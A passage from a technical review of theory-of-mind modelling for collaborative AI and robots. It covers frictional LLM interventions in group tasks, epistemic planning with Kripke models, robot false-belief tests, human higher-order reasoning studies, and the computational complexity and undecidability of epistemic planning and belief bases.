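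The comparison models used the same data. One learned by imitating highly rated interventions. Two others, DPO and IPO, learned from the pairs, and PPO used reinforcement learning with a separate model that scored its output. GPT-4o then judged how often each beat the imitation model:

| Conversations | PPO | IPO | DPO | Frictional agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card puzzle | 68.9% | 70.1% | 70.8% | 75.7% |
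| Weights Task, simulated | 73.6% | 83.0% | 82.9% | 91.5% |
| Weights Task, real | 76.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% | 90.9% |

On the real Weights Task transcripts, the lead over DPO is smaller than the standard error of about three points. GPT-4o also wrote and scored the training examples, so the results mainly show which model best learned GPT-4o's preferences. They don't measure what a group would do after hearing the intervention.

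### Simulated groups

In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) let the conversation continue. Copies of GPT-4o-mini played the group members, and a trained agent intervened on every turn. In a second condition, the members were instructed to acknowledge each intervention but not act on it. For the Weights Task, the table gives the number of claims the group shared at the end, reduced according to its error rate.

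| Intervention agent | Card puzzle solved | Solved when members resist | Shared claims, Weights Task | Shared claims when members resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frictional agent | 48.5% | 52.6% | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| DPO | 41.8% | 42.8% | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| PPO | 40.9% | 38.2% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| IPO | 35.2% | 39.1% | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Imitation of single interventions | 35.5% | 28.3% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Imitation of whole dialogues | 36.9% | 47.4% | 4.8 | 3.8 |

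When members did not have to resist, DPO groups agreed on slightly more claims in the Weights Task than the frictional agent's groups, but on average 16.6% of their claims were wrong, compared with 7.1% for the frictional agent's groups. A robot that counted only agreements would miss this difference in error rate.

Oddly, groups agreed on more when their members were resisting. Nath and colleagues suggest that the members kept rephrasing the same points, such as "purple is heavier than green", until they agreed on them. Some of the increase may therefore be repetition. Every group in the comparison had an intervention agent, so the results do not show that intervening is better than not intervening.

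The robot will sometimes receive interventions itself, and it needs to resist bad ones. Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, argue that standard training leaves models poor at telling helpful suggestions from misleading ones. In their example, the cards are U, S, 8 and 9, and someone suggests turning over the 8. A good partner recognises that the 8 is irrelevant and turns over U and 9. Their method rewards success at the task and penalises a model if its answer is very different from the one it would give if told that the suggestion won't help.

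### A trial with people

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested a different AI facilitator on 138 groups of three people, who chatted online about which of three job candidates to hire. Each person had information that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining what they knew.

The facilitator was not given the right answer. After each new message, GPT-5 scored how much three kinds of remark would help: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or an argument for another candidate. It wrote a remark only if the top score exceeded 70 out of 100, and discarded it if somebody had spoken in the meantime.

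All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6%) and in 26 of 46 with one (56.5%). The result was the same whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Groups revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate with a shared facilitator and 1.7 without one.

This is the best evidence here that an AI can help people pool what they know. Still, a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous, so some of the gain may come from persuading the last dissenter. The design also can't show which kind of remark helped. In an earlier experiment, Córdova and colleagues reported that facilitation increased the information people shared but did not reliably improve their decisions (*Bringing Everyone to the Table*, 2025).

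### When an interruption is worth it

People in the trial reported no more mental effort with a facilitator than without one. But a robot that starts talking while you are reading a scale is harder to ignore than a message in a chat window. Some people also mind interruptions more than others. *Drag or Traction* (2026) studied designers using AI tools with deliberate obstacles and found that those who saw the obstacles as a threat to their efficiency resisted them most, whatever the potential benefit.

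Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs*, give a rule for asking a clarifying question instead of going ahead. If C is the cost of asking, and λ and η are the weights the designer gives to interruptions and risk, the agent should ask when:

λC < η × (expected risk if it goes ahead − expected risk if it asks)

The proof assumes that both actions earn the same immediate reward. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that it has picked the wrong block. A wrong block wastes a minute, asking takes five seconds and reveals whether the block is right, and both weights are 1. Going ahead without asking wastes an average of 12 seconds, so the robot should ask. If the chance of error is below one in twelve, it should go ahead without asking.

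Interrupting is less worthwhile if the human would spot the mistake at once, because the mistake would then waste only a few seconds. The misunderstandings most worth an interruption are those that neither party would notice. Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, look for these in recordings of one person guiding another along a route when their maps don't quite match. One map may show two wheat fields where the other shows one. The guide may then mean one field while the follower thinks of another, and each assumes they agree.

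For every reference, their program compares four things: what the speaker means, what the listener takes it to mean, what the speaker thinks the listener understood, and what the listener thinks the speaker meant. It found 65% of the misunderstandings in the test conversations, but only 26% without the last two, which are second-order beliefs. GPT-5 supplied those beliefs after also reading what was said later in the conversation, so a robot working live would probably find fewer misunderstandings.

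Zhu and colleagues also used the results to train models to decide when to intervene. The two successful methods scored F1 values of 0.416 and 0.417, hardly better than the untrained model's 0.410 given the same summary of its own beliefs. A third method scored 0.603 by intervening every time. It had learned only which of two replies was better and had no measure of when to stay quiet. The frictional agent also learned from pairs of replies, and its tests always required it to say something, so they don't show whether it can judge when to stay quiet.

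### How much of this is logic

Epistemic logic has been used very little so far to model disagreement and resistance to new information. Nath and colleagues point out that an evidence model could represent a frictive state, but they describe the state to their language model in plain English and include only first-order beliefs. This description may matter less than expected. In a separate comparison by a scoring model, a version trained without the description beat DPO in 74.0% of card-puzzle cases, against 75.6% for the full version. The full version's advantage was much clearer against IPO.

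Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy represent an agent's belief as probabilities over hidden states, without relations for what other agents can rule out. The facilitator in the human trial used no model of belief. *Mind the Gap* comes closest, since it uses fixed rules to compare beliefs about beliefs. However, a language model has to supply those beliefs, and no event model updates them.

Nath and colleagues suggest using a common ground tracker to check a frictive state before the agent speaks. With trackers as unreliable as TRACE, this would block some good interventions and allow some bad ones, but an accurate tracker could make interruptions much shorter. An agent that detects only a disagreement about the purple block might ask all three participants to think again, whereas an agent that also tracks who saw each weighing could speak only to the participant who missed one and let the other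 two continue.

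## Robots that plan with a model of the human's beliefs

A robot that knows one participant missed a weighing still has to decide whether to describe the weighing to him, repeat it or wait for him to ask. *Epistemic planning* means choosing actions that reach a goal while working out how each action changes what everyone knows or believes. Speaking and looking count as actions, just as lifting a block does, so a planner can compare them.

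### The planning task

Bolander and colleagues define an epistemic planning task as a triple (s₀, A, γ):

- s₀ is the initial epistemic state, a Kripke model in which some worlds are *designated*. These are the worlds that may be actual as far as the planning agent knows.
- A is the action library, a finite set of event models, each labelled with the agent who performs the action.
- γ is the goal formula.

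In the story of the missing glasses, the goal is C(K_h g₁ ∨ K_h g₂), where g₁ means that the glasses are in the first box and g₂ that they are in the second. That is, it must be common knowledge that the human knows where the glasses are. Bolander and colleagues require every goal to be stated as common knowledge, because otherwise one agent might keep working after the other had reached the goal.

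An action is applicable in a state if, at every designated world, at least one of the action's designated events can happen. For example, nobody can plan to take a block from box 1 if the block is in box 2 in one of the designated worlds.

The *perspective shift* of a state s to agent i, written sⁱ, keeps the model but changes which worlds are designated. The new designated worlds are all the worlds that can be reached by R_i from an old designated world. The robot can repeat the shift to find what the human knows about the robot's knowledge.

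When the robot's plan includes an action by the human, the planner checks that the action is applicable in s^h, from her point of view. If every action in the plan is applicable from the point of view of the agent who performs it, the plan is *implicitly coordinated*, and the two can carry it out without agreeing on it first.

### Fetch, tell or stay silent

*Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2020) gives an example that fits the weighing table. The human wants the purple block, which is in one of two closed boxes. The robot knows the block is in box 1, but she does not. The model has one world for each box, and only the box 1 world is designated.

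The shortest plan is for her to take the block from box 1, and an ordinary planner would accept it because the block is there. A planner that shifts to her perspective rejects it, because both worlds are then designated and box 1 is empty in one of them, so the action is not applicable. The robot can instead fetch the block and hand it over, or announce that it is in box 1 and let her take it. Bolander points out that announcing is the only optimal solution if speaking has a lower action cost than moving things.

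Bolander's example covers only fixed sequences of actions. If plans can branch, the human can also look into box 1 and then take the block from whichever box it is in. Suppose speaking takes 2 seconds, looking into a box takes 4, and picking up or handing over the block takes 5.

| Plan | Time | Works if she saw the block go into box 1? | Works if she saw nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stays silent, she takes the block | 5 s | yes | no |
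| Robot says where it is, she takes it | 7 s | yes | yes |
| Robot stays silent, she looks and then takes it | 9 s | yes | yes |
| Robot fetches it and hands it over | 10 s | yes | yes |

The robot should stay silent if the human saw where the block went, and tell her if she didn't. If she can't reach the boxes, the library no longer includes her actions, so the robot has to fetch the block.

If the robot doesn't know whether she saw, its model needs designated worlds for both cases. Announcing takes 7 seconds in either case and silence takes up to 9, so a planner that minimises the worst case will announce. But if there is a 90% chance that she saw, silence takes 5.4 seconds on average. Bolander and colleagues' planner minimises the worst case, counted in steps, so a robot that plans this way may often tell people things they already know.

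Now suppose she saw the block go into box 2 but didn't see the robot move it to box 1. From her point of view, the only possible world has the block in box 2, so she will reach into the wrong box without asking. The robot should tell her the block has moved, but Bolander and colleagues' planner can't represent this case because it uses S5, which doesn't allow false beliefs.

### The robot that passed false-belief tests

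Dissing and Bolander's robot, Pepper, can represent false beliefs, but it answers questions and follows fixed rules instead of planning. Two depth cameras on tripods watch the table and the people behind it. Software recognises faces and body poses, and printed markers identify the coloured cubes and the numbered boxes. The system turns what the cameras record into updates of the Kripke model:

1. If a person's hand enters a small sphere around a cube, the person has picked it up.
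2. If the cube then disappears at the opening of a box, the person has put it in that box.
3. The program turns this into an action that makes "the cube is in the box" true, and updates everyone's beliefs as in Bolander's treatment of Sally and Anne.
4. If a person enters or leaves, the program changes who sees whom. It assumes that everyone in the room sees everyone else there.

The robot answers "Where does A believe that B believes the red cube is?" by finding the box x for which B_A B_B In(red, x) is true.

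Fifty people who had not interacted with the robot before played the roles of Sally and Anne in 25 runs. The robot inferred their false beliefs correctly every time, but in most runs someone had to repeat at least one action because the cameras had missed it, usually because the person had moved a cube so fast that its marker blurred. The results therefore show that the reasoning works when the cameras capture every action, but in real use they will often miss some.

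Dissing and Bolander also wrote a new second-order task. The red cube starts in box 1, and A leaves. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves, and C moves it back. A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again. A and B now both know where the cube is, but each believes that the other thinks it is in box 1. The robot answered correctly without extra programming. The logic allows beliefs of any order, but they demonstrate it only up to the second order.

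The robot follows two fixed rules for when to volunteer information. If someone says they have come for the red cube, the robot looks for a box x that satisfies In(red, x) ∧ ¬B_i In(red, x), and if it finds one, it tells them where the cube is. Dissing and Bolander describe this as a test for a false belief, but the formula is also true of someone who has no belief about where the cube is, and that person needs to be told too.

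The other rule applies when someone reaches for a box. The robot assumes that they want something they believe is inside, and tells them if it is no longer there. In both cases the robot can correct a false belief, but its logic cannot represent the listener revising that belief, just as it could not represent Sally revising hers when she opened the box.

### Planning without an agreement

Bolander and colleagues replaced such fixed rules with a planner. It produces a *policy*, which specifies what each agent should do in each state that may arise. An agent must do the same thing in any two states it can't tell apart, so the planner reduces every state to a standard minimal form, which makes states that satisfy the same formulas identical.

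The planner's search alternates between nodes where it needs only one action that works and nodes where it must be able to succeed whatever the outcome. It accepts a policy only if every run that the acting agents consider possible reaches the goal.

In the first of three test problems, a robot and a human are each looking for a cube, and each can reach two of four closed boxes. The robot's policy is to look into the boxes it can reach and tell the human if it finds the human's cube. It says nothing about any other cubes, although nobody wrote a rule against mentioning them.

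In the second problem, agents have to pass each other on a grid without communicating, and each knows only its own destination. The new planner was 19 times faster than an earlier one by Engesser and colleagues on the largest instance that both solved. The earlier planner was faster on small instances but exceeded the 48-hour time limit on the three largest. The reduction to minimal form only slowed the new planner down here, because no states could be merged.

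In the third problem, designed to show the effect of the reduction, two agents take turns flipping a coin in private. The reduction keeps the model to at most two worlds, whereas without it the number of worlds doubles with every flip.

Bolander and colleagues also ran the planner on Pepper for the first two problems. After each action it observes, the robot follows its policy, waits if it is someone else's turn, or makes a new plan if somebody has done something unexpected. Only one agent can act at a time, so lights on the robot show the human when she may act. Taking turns is acceptable in a demonstration, but people weighing blocks constantly act at the same time.

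Other researchers have used implicit coordination for teams of robots that cannot communicate. *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bramblett, Reasoner and Bezzo, 2025) describes a system in which each robot reasons up to the third order and moves so that the others can tell which task it is heading for. Bramblett, Reasoner and Bezzo tested the system in simulation and on physical robots. *Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations* (2026) adds a "fetch" action, in which a robot that has found a task meets another to steer it towards the task. Neither system has a human partner, and a person might not notice such signals or might read them differently.

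### Dealing with false beliefs before they do harm

A robot can give a person a false belief by moving something while they are away. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2023), in *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, argue that the robot should anticipate false beliefs that would harm the task, as well as detect and react to them.

Shvo, Hari and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*, built a planner for the Pepper robot that uses the logic KD45, so it can represent false beliefs. In their kitchen example, Alice puts a bowl in the first cabinet and leaves, and Bob moves it to the second. When Alice comes back and takes out a can of soup, Pepper infers that she wants to make soup and will look for the bowl in the first cabinet.

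Pepper's goal is to remove the disagreement about which plans will work, but agreement alone is not enough. If Pepper told Alice that the bowl is not in the first cabinet and then moved it somewhere new, they would agree that neither plan would work, but she would still have no bowl. Shvo and colleagues therefore require at least one plan that Pepper believes will work and believes Alice believes will work. Pepper can meet this requirement by telling her that the bowl is in the second cabinet or by putting it back in the first, which makes her belief true.

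To plan quickly, they store beliefs as a list of simple statements, such as "Alice believes the bowl is in the first cabinet", and translate the problem into one an ordinary planner can solve. The planner can represent Alice being wrong about where the bowl is. But because the statements can't contain "or", it can't represent her knowing that the bowl is in one of two cabinets without knowing which.

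People can also disagree about the rules of a task. In an example from *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zhang and Williams, 2023), a robot fetches a mug or a glass while a human gets coffee or juice. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the human may not know this. The robot can explain the rule, announce that they are making coffee, or wait for her to choose a drink and then fetch the right container. If she has already chosen and the robot doesn't know which drink, it can wait or ask.

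The model ranks worlds by plausibility, and each world contains a set of constraints on the task instead of a list of facts about the room. The robot's world includes the rule about containers, but the world the human finds most plausible does not. The planner simulates several steps ahead to choose between acting and speaking. The planner assumes that everyone sees every action, so it would not help someone who had been out of the room.

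### A planner for people who leave the table

Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024) deal with that case in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions*. A human and a robot have to sort cubes from two tables into two boxes, with a separate box for each table's cubes. While the human is at the other table getting a white cube, the robot puts the red cube in box 1.

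As far as she knows, the red cube could still be on the table, in the robot's hand, in box 1 or in box 2. When she comes back, she can see that it is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand. If the boxes are transparent, she can also see which box it is in, and the robot doesn't need to say anything. If they are opaque, two worlds remain, and she doesn't know which box to use for the white cube.

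The robot can answer her question when she asks, or tell her that box 2 is empty. If there is also a yellow cube to go with the red one, it can wait for her to return and then put the yellow cube in box 1 while she watches, which shows her where the red one is. The earlier planner would always have the robot speak as soon as she returned.

Shekhar and colleagues found no standard planner to compare with theirs, so they report how it performed on nine problems. In the table, "unseen actions" is the largest number of actions the robot may take while the human is away.

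| Problem | Unseen actions | Most worlds in a state | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cubes, transparent boxes | 2 | 4 | 9 seconds |
| 2 cubes, opaque boxes | 2 | 4 | 14 seconds |
| 3 cubes, transparent boxes | 2 | 7 | 10 minutes |
| 3 cubes, opaque boxes | 2 | 7 | 16 minutes |
| 3 cubes, transparent boxes | 4 | 14 | 2.8 hours |
| 3 cubes, opaque boxes | 4 | 14 | 3.5 hours |
| Cooking | 2 | 3 | 38 seconds |
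| Cooking | 3 | 4 | 2.5 minutes |
| Cooking | 4 | 5 | 9 minutes |

The planner runs before the task begins, so nobody has to wait for it. But three and a half hours is a long time to plan for three cubes, and a different arrangement would need a new plan.

The planner also assumes the human knows what the robot can do and what its part of the task is. This determines which worlds she considers possible when she returns. Someone new to the robot might assume it does nothing unless told to, and would then be surprised to find the red cube gone.

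### Tests with people

Three later studies tested other kinds of belief model with people. In *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning*, Hsu, Defranco and colleagues (2025) combined probabilities with a record of what the human last saw. In *Can You Handle The Truth?*, Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) used a Bayesian network, which calculates how likely each belief is from the available evidence. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) used a language model to estimate the human's private goal.

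| System | Model of the human | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Dissing and Bolander | epistemic logic | 50 people with a physical robot |
| Bolander and colleagues | epistemic logic | computer benchmarks, demonstrations on a physical robot |
| Shvo and colleagues | epistemic logic | computer tests, a study using videos of a physical robot |
| Zhang and Williams | epistemic logic | computer tests |
| Shekhar and colleagues | epistemic logic | computer tests |
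| Hsu and colleagues | probabilities and last-seen record | 27 people with a simulated robot |
| Hellou and colleagues | Bayesian network | 98 people with a physical robot |
| *Structured LLM Reasoning* | language model | pilot with 5 people |

Participants worked with the robot themselves in four of these eight cases, and the researchers ran only computer tests in two. Participants interacted directly with only one of the five systems based on epistemic logic, Dissing and Bolander's, which did not plan. No study in the table compares an epistemic planner with a simpler one in live work with people.

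Shvo and colleagues' robot, Pepper, also does less on its own in the videos than it seems to. Pepper can't handle objects well, so the researchers programmed its arm movements in advance. In one scene they paused the recording to put a phone charger in its hand, and in another they closed a door themselves. The robot's voice is a distorted recording of their own.

In a study by Hsu and colleagues, participants cooked steak with a simulated robot. The screen blacked out whatever the human character could not see. The robot took small detours to keep the human informed. For example, it walked beside her for three time steps so that she would notice the onion it was carrying. The comparison robot assumed that she saw everything.

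In one kitchen, people working with the first robot had fewer outdated beliefs and interrupted their own tasks less often. In the other kitchen, which was built around an island, there was no significant difference, probably because people could see almost everything when they delivered a dish. Modelling a person's view therefore seems to help when that person misses things. A detour can only inform people who understand why the robot is taking it, and participants sometimes found the robot's actions confusing.

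In Hellou and colleagues' experiment, participants watched three coloured balls go into three boxes. While the participants were out of the room filling in a questionnaire, the experimenter swapped two of the balls. When they came back, they asked the robot Pepper for the balls in a certain order. Pepper told 50 of the participants that a ball had moved, and went along with the mistake of the other 48.

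Only 8 of the 50 accepted the correction. The two groups also did not differ in how much they trusted the robot or how warm and competent they found it. The low acceptance rate is a problem for any planner that treats the robot's statements as public announcements, which listeners always believe.

The result changes the best plan for the purple block if the human wrongly believes that it is in box 2. The robot could tell her that the block is in box 1, and fetch it if she doesn't believe that. This takes 7 seconds if she accepts the correction and 12 if she doesn't, so it is faster on average than fetching the block straight away (10 seconds) only if she is more than 40% likely to accept. At the 16% acceptance rate in the experiment, it would take 11.2 seconds on average.

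That rate may be unusually low. Participants had seen the balls go into the boxes, had no reason to suspect a swap, and were not supposed to look inside. At the weighing table, the robot could open box 1 and show her the block. If that takes 4 seconds, she has the block after 9 seconds and doesn't have to rely on what the robot tells her.

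## Ideal reasoners and the cost of computation

The human and the robot know that the red block weighs 10 grams. They have found that the blue block balances the red one, that the green block balances red and blue together, and that the purple block balances red and green together. The purple block therefore weighs 30 grams in every world the human considers possible, so under the model's definition of knowledge she knows its weight, whether or not she has done the sum.

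Logicians call this assumption *logical omniscience*. It keeps the logic simple, but it misdescribes people, and a machine that tries to compute every consequence can run out of time or memory.

### Knowing everything that follows

Omniscience comes straight from the rule for K_a. Suppose that at world w, agent a knows φ and also knows that φ implies ψ.

1. Let v be any world to which R_a links w.
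2. K_a φ is true at w, so φ is true at v.
3. K_a(φ → ψ) is true at w, so φ → ψ is true at v.
4. It follows that ψ is true at v.
5. The same goes for every such v, so K_a ψ is true at w.

A logical truth holds in every world, so agents also know all logical truths, including those nobody has proved. Belief follows the same rule as knowledge, so modelling belief instead doesn't avoid the problem.

Now the human says, "I don't know what purple weighs." The robot is certain that she watched the first two weighings but unsure whether she watched the third. In every world where she watched it, she knows the weight according to the model, so her statement is false there. The robot deletes those worlds, concludes that she missed the weighing and sets it up again. In fact she had watched it and only needed help adding 10 and 20. If the robot had been certain that she watched the third weighing, her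 remark would have made it delete every world.

The assumption can also keep a robot quiet when it should speak. If she is about to put the purple block on a kitchen scale that breaks above 25 grams, a robot that warns people only about things they don't know will say nothing. Lorini and Romero point out that standard epistemic logic can represent what a robot thinks a human could believe with enough time to reason, but not what it thinks the human actually believes. *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* warns that overrating a human colleague's reasoning could be dangerous in a rescue team.

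### How many orders people manage

Epistemic logic also lets agents reason about beliefs of any order. In *How Well Do People Perform on Novel Logic Puzzles*, Minculescu, Top and colleagues (2025) tested students on versions of a puzzle called Cheryl's Birthday. Cheryl lists ten dates, one of which is her birthday: May 17 and 18, June 14, July 16 and 18, August 15, 16 and 17, and September 14 and 15. She tells Albert the month and Bernard the day. Albert says he doesn't know the date. Bernard says he didn't know at first but now does.

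If the month were June, which has only one date, Albert would have known the birthday, so his remark rules out June 14. Bernard can learn the answer from this only if his day is 14, so the birthday is September 14. The puzzle is second-order because solving it means working out what Bernard knows about what Albert knows.

The table gives results for the 42 students who finished all eight puzzles. They had pen and paper, and guessing would have been right about 8% of the time. The last column comes from *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Valle, Massaro and colleagues, 2015), in which 20 young adults answered two-choice questions about characters in short stories.

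| Order | Puzzles solved | Average time per puzzle | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.1% | 131 seconds | 100% |
| 2 | 51.2% | 194 seconds | 100% |
| 3 | 34.5% | 258 seconds | 89% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 262 seconds | 87% |
| 5 | not tested | not tested | 95% |

Guessing explains part of the large gap between the two tests. If everyone who doesn't know the answer picks one of two at random, a score of 87% means that about 74% knew it. The same young adults also did much worse when they had to predict what a character with a false belief would do and explain why, earning 67% of the available marks for second-order beliefs and 49% for third-order ones.

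In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) collected 29,259 answers to true-or-false statements about stories. The human scores ranged from 82% to 98% for second- to fifth-order beliefs, using the table's numbering. These scores are based on the majority answer to each statement, so they don't show how often individuals were wrong. For example, if 60% of people judged each statement correctly, the score would be 100%.

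A question that contains four nested beliefs may also be answerable without reasoning about all four. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) examined story tests written for language models and found that only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in one of them, Hi-ToM, needed all four orders. In 85% of them, the right answer matched the answer to a simpler question or the object's real location. Stories written for people may contain similar shortcuts. The puzzles instead underestimate how deeply people can reason because, as Minculescu and colleagues acknowledge, the higher-order ones also have more steps to remember.

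*Does Amy Know Ben Knows You Know Your Cards?* (Cedegao, Ham and Holliday, 2021) used a card game with four aces and four eights. Three players get two cards each and can see everyone's cards but their own. They take turns saying whether they know what they hold. A player who sees four eights knows that she has two aces, so if she says "I don't know", the others can infer that she doesn't see four of a kind. The 211 participants each played with two computer players that never made mistakes, and won an average of 4.16 games out of 10. They did much worse in games that required more than the first level of reasoning.

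Ordinary dynamic epistemic logic with some random guessing predicted the players' moves badly. In the best model, players reasoned to a limited depth and could forget to delete a world. By one of the two statistical criteria, though, adding the depth limit did not significantly improve on forgetting alone. Top, Jonker and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Theory of Mind Models Based on Public Announcement Logic*, fitted a different model to the same games and classed most players as second-order reasoners, whereas Cedegao and colleagues had classed most as first-order.

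So designers have no exact limit to copy. But the puzzle solvers got two-thirds of their third-order answers wrong, even with a pencil and several minutes to think. A robot at the table should not rely on the human working out a third-order belief within a few seconds. If it matters that she knows the robot has seen the result, the robot should tell her.

Machines may not have the same difficulty. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), language models had to plan and act to give other agents particular beliefs. Older models did worse when the target was a second-order belief, but newer ones did about as well on second-order targets as on first-order ones.

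### How the models grow

When a robot uses Kripke models, the number of worlds can grow exponentially. For example, the robot might put blocks one at a time into either a left or a right box while the human's back is turned. For each block, there are two possible events that she can't tell apart, and both can happen in every world, so the product update doubles the number of worlds. Starting from one world, n blocks give 2ⁿ worlds, so ten blocks give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. She can't rule out any of them, so her accessibility relation links every world to every world, which for twenty blocks makes about 1.1 trillion links. At five seconds a block, the robot places all twenty in under two minutes.

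Planners merge worlds that satisfy the same formulas, which kept the model small when two agents repeatedly flipped a single coin. Merging doesn't help here, because every world puts the blocks in different places. A short list of facts doesn't guarantee a small model either. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025) explain in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* that the same combination of facts can appear in many worlds that differ in what the agents believe, so models can keep growing as a plan gets longer.

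Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the size of the input. The table combines results from *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures* (2019), *Design of a Solver for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2019) and Lorini and Romero. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in its class.

| Problem | Complexity | What the class means |
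|---|---|---|
| Is a formula true in a given Kripke model? | P-complete | solvable in polynomial time |
| Could it be true in some model, with one agent? | NP-complete | a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time |
| The same, with two or more agents | PSPACE-complete | polynomial memory is enough, but known methods may take exponential time |
| The same, with common knowledge | EXPTIME-complete | exponential time |
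| The same, with event models | NEXPTIME-complete | a proposed solution can be checked in exponential time |

The first problem is *model checking* and the others are *satisfiability* problems. A robot that already has a model needs only model checking, but the computation required depends on the size of the model, which may contain a million worlds. If the robot has only a list of statements about who knows what and has to determine whether they can all be true, it must solve a satisfiability problem, which is harder.

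### When no planner can always answer

Finding a plan is harder still. Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved in 2011 that epistemic planning is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every planning task whether a plan exists. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), this holds even with two agents, no common knowledge and no events that change physical facts.

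Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, gives a proof that shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses a puzzle called Post's Correspondence Problem. Each tile has a string of 0s and 1s on top and another below, and the player may use each tile as often as she likes. The aim is to lay tiles in a row so that the top and bottom spell the same string. With the tiles 0 over 01 and 10 over 0, laying one of each in that order gives 010 on both lines. No algorithm can say for every set of tiles whether this is possible. Achilleos turns each set into a planning task:

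1. The Kripke model has two branches of worlds, one for the top string and one for the bottom.
2. For each tile, there is an action that lengthens the two branches by that tile's strings.
3. Another action ends this building stage.
4. After that, the available actions remove the last symbol from both branches, provided the two symbols match.
5. The plan reaches its goal when it has emptied both branches.

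A plan exists exactly when the tile puzzle has a solution, so an algorithm that could settle every planning task could also settle every tile puzzle. The simplest version of the proof needs only ten basic facts. The unlimited memory comes from the chains of worlds, which can grow as long as the plan requires.

A planner that tries plans in order of length will eventually find one that works if one exists, but otherwise it may search forever. A robot therefore needs a time limit, and running out of time doesn't prove that no plan would have worked.

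Restricting the tasks can make the problem decidable again.

| Restriction | Is plan existence decidable? |
|---|---|
| Preconditions mention knowledge without nesting it, and no event changes physical facts | no |
| A single agent with negative introspection | yes |
| Preconditions and postconditions mention only physical facts | yes, but planning can be extremely slow |
| Preconditions mention only physical facts, and no event changes them | yes (PSPACE-complete) |
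| As above, with only certain kinds of action, such as public and private announcements | yes (NP-complete) |

Achilleos settled the previously open case in the first row. This case matters for conversation because a speaker who honestly says "it balances" must know that it balances, and this precondition involves knowledge without nesting. The decidable cases with several agents do not allow such preconditions, so a planner restricted to them can have the human announce a result but can't require her to know it first.

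In *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)*, Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023) restrict the logic instead of the actions by adding the axiom K_a K_b φ → K_b K_a φ, which means that if a knows that b knows something, then b knows that a knows it. This makes planning decidable, but it rules out the case of the robot behind the one-way screen, where the robot knows that the human knows the scale balances, but she doesn't know that the robot knows this. A designer who wants the robot to notice such asymmetries can't accept the axiom.

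Briglia and colleagues keep the full language and try to speed up the search for a plan. They train a neural network on models from solved tasks to estimate how far a model is from the goal, and the planner first explores the models that seem closest to it. This improved on standard search in their tests. Planning in the full language is still undecidable, and the first plan found may not be the shortest.

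### Sentences in place of worlds

A *belief base* is a list of the sentences an agent holds true. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (Lorini, 2018) uses it to distinguish explicit from implicit belief. An agent h *explicitly* believes α (△_h α) if α is in her base, and *implicitly* believes α (□_h α) if α follows from her base together with the common ground. The base doesn't have to contain everything that follows from it.

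After the three weighings, the human's base contains the weight of red and the three balances. The formula □_h(purple = 30) is true and △_h(purple = 30) is false. A robot with this model can tell that she has enough information to work out the answer but hasn't done so, and it can offer the sum instead of repeating the weighing.

Lorini and Romero developed the idea for human–robot interaction. In their example, the robot moves a black ball from box 1 to box 2 while the human watches. Both then explicitly believe that the ball is in box 2, and the robot explicitly believes that the human does. The robot believes only implicitly that the human believes the ball is not in box 1. If the human then moves away and the robot moves a grey ball, the human's belief base stays the same.

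In Lorini and Romero's logic, an event that some agents miss adds sentences to the belief bases of those who noticed it, whereas ordinary product update needs one copy of the model for those who noticed and another for those who didn't. Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete in their logic, even with actions, and NEXPTIME-complete in full dynamic epistemic logic.

This saving makes model checking harder, since the problem is easy on a Kripke model written out in full but PSPACE-complete on belief bases. Lorini and Romero prove such bounds without timing a program, but later papers report computing times. The model checker in *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)* (2023) took under a quarter of a second on every version of one example. On another example, with larger belief bases, its time rose from 0.08 to 91 seconds as the problem grew, and it failed on the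 two largest versions. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)* (2024) reports times from 0.07 to 5.67 seconds on its example. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable before a robot fetches something but too long in the middle of a conversation.

Belief bases also have the opposite problem, because they leave out obvious inferences that people do make. Someone whose base contains "blue weighs 10 and green weighs 20" as one sentence doesn't explicitly believe that blue weighs 10, because that sentence isn't in the base. A better account would fall between the two extremes, for example by limiting the number of inference steps an agent can take.

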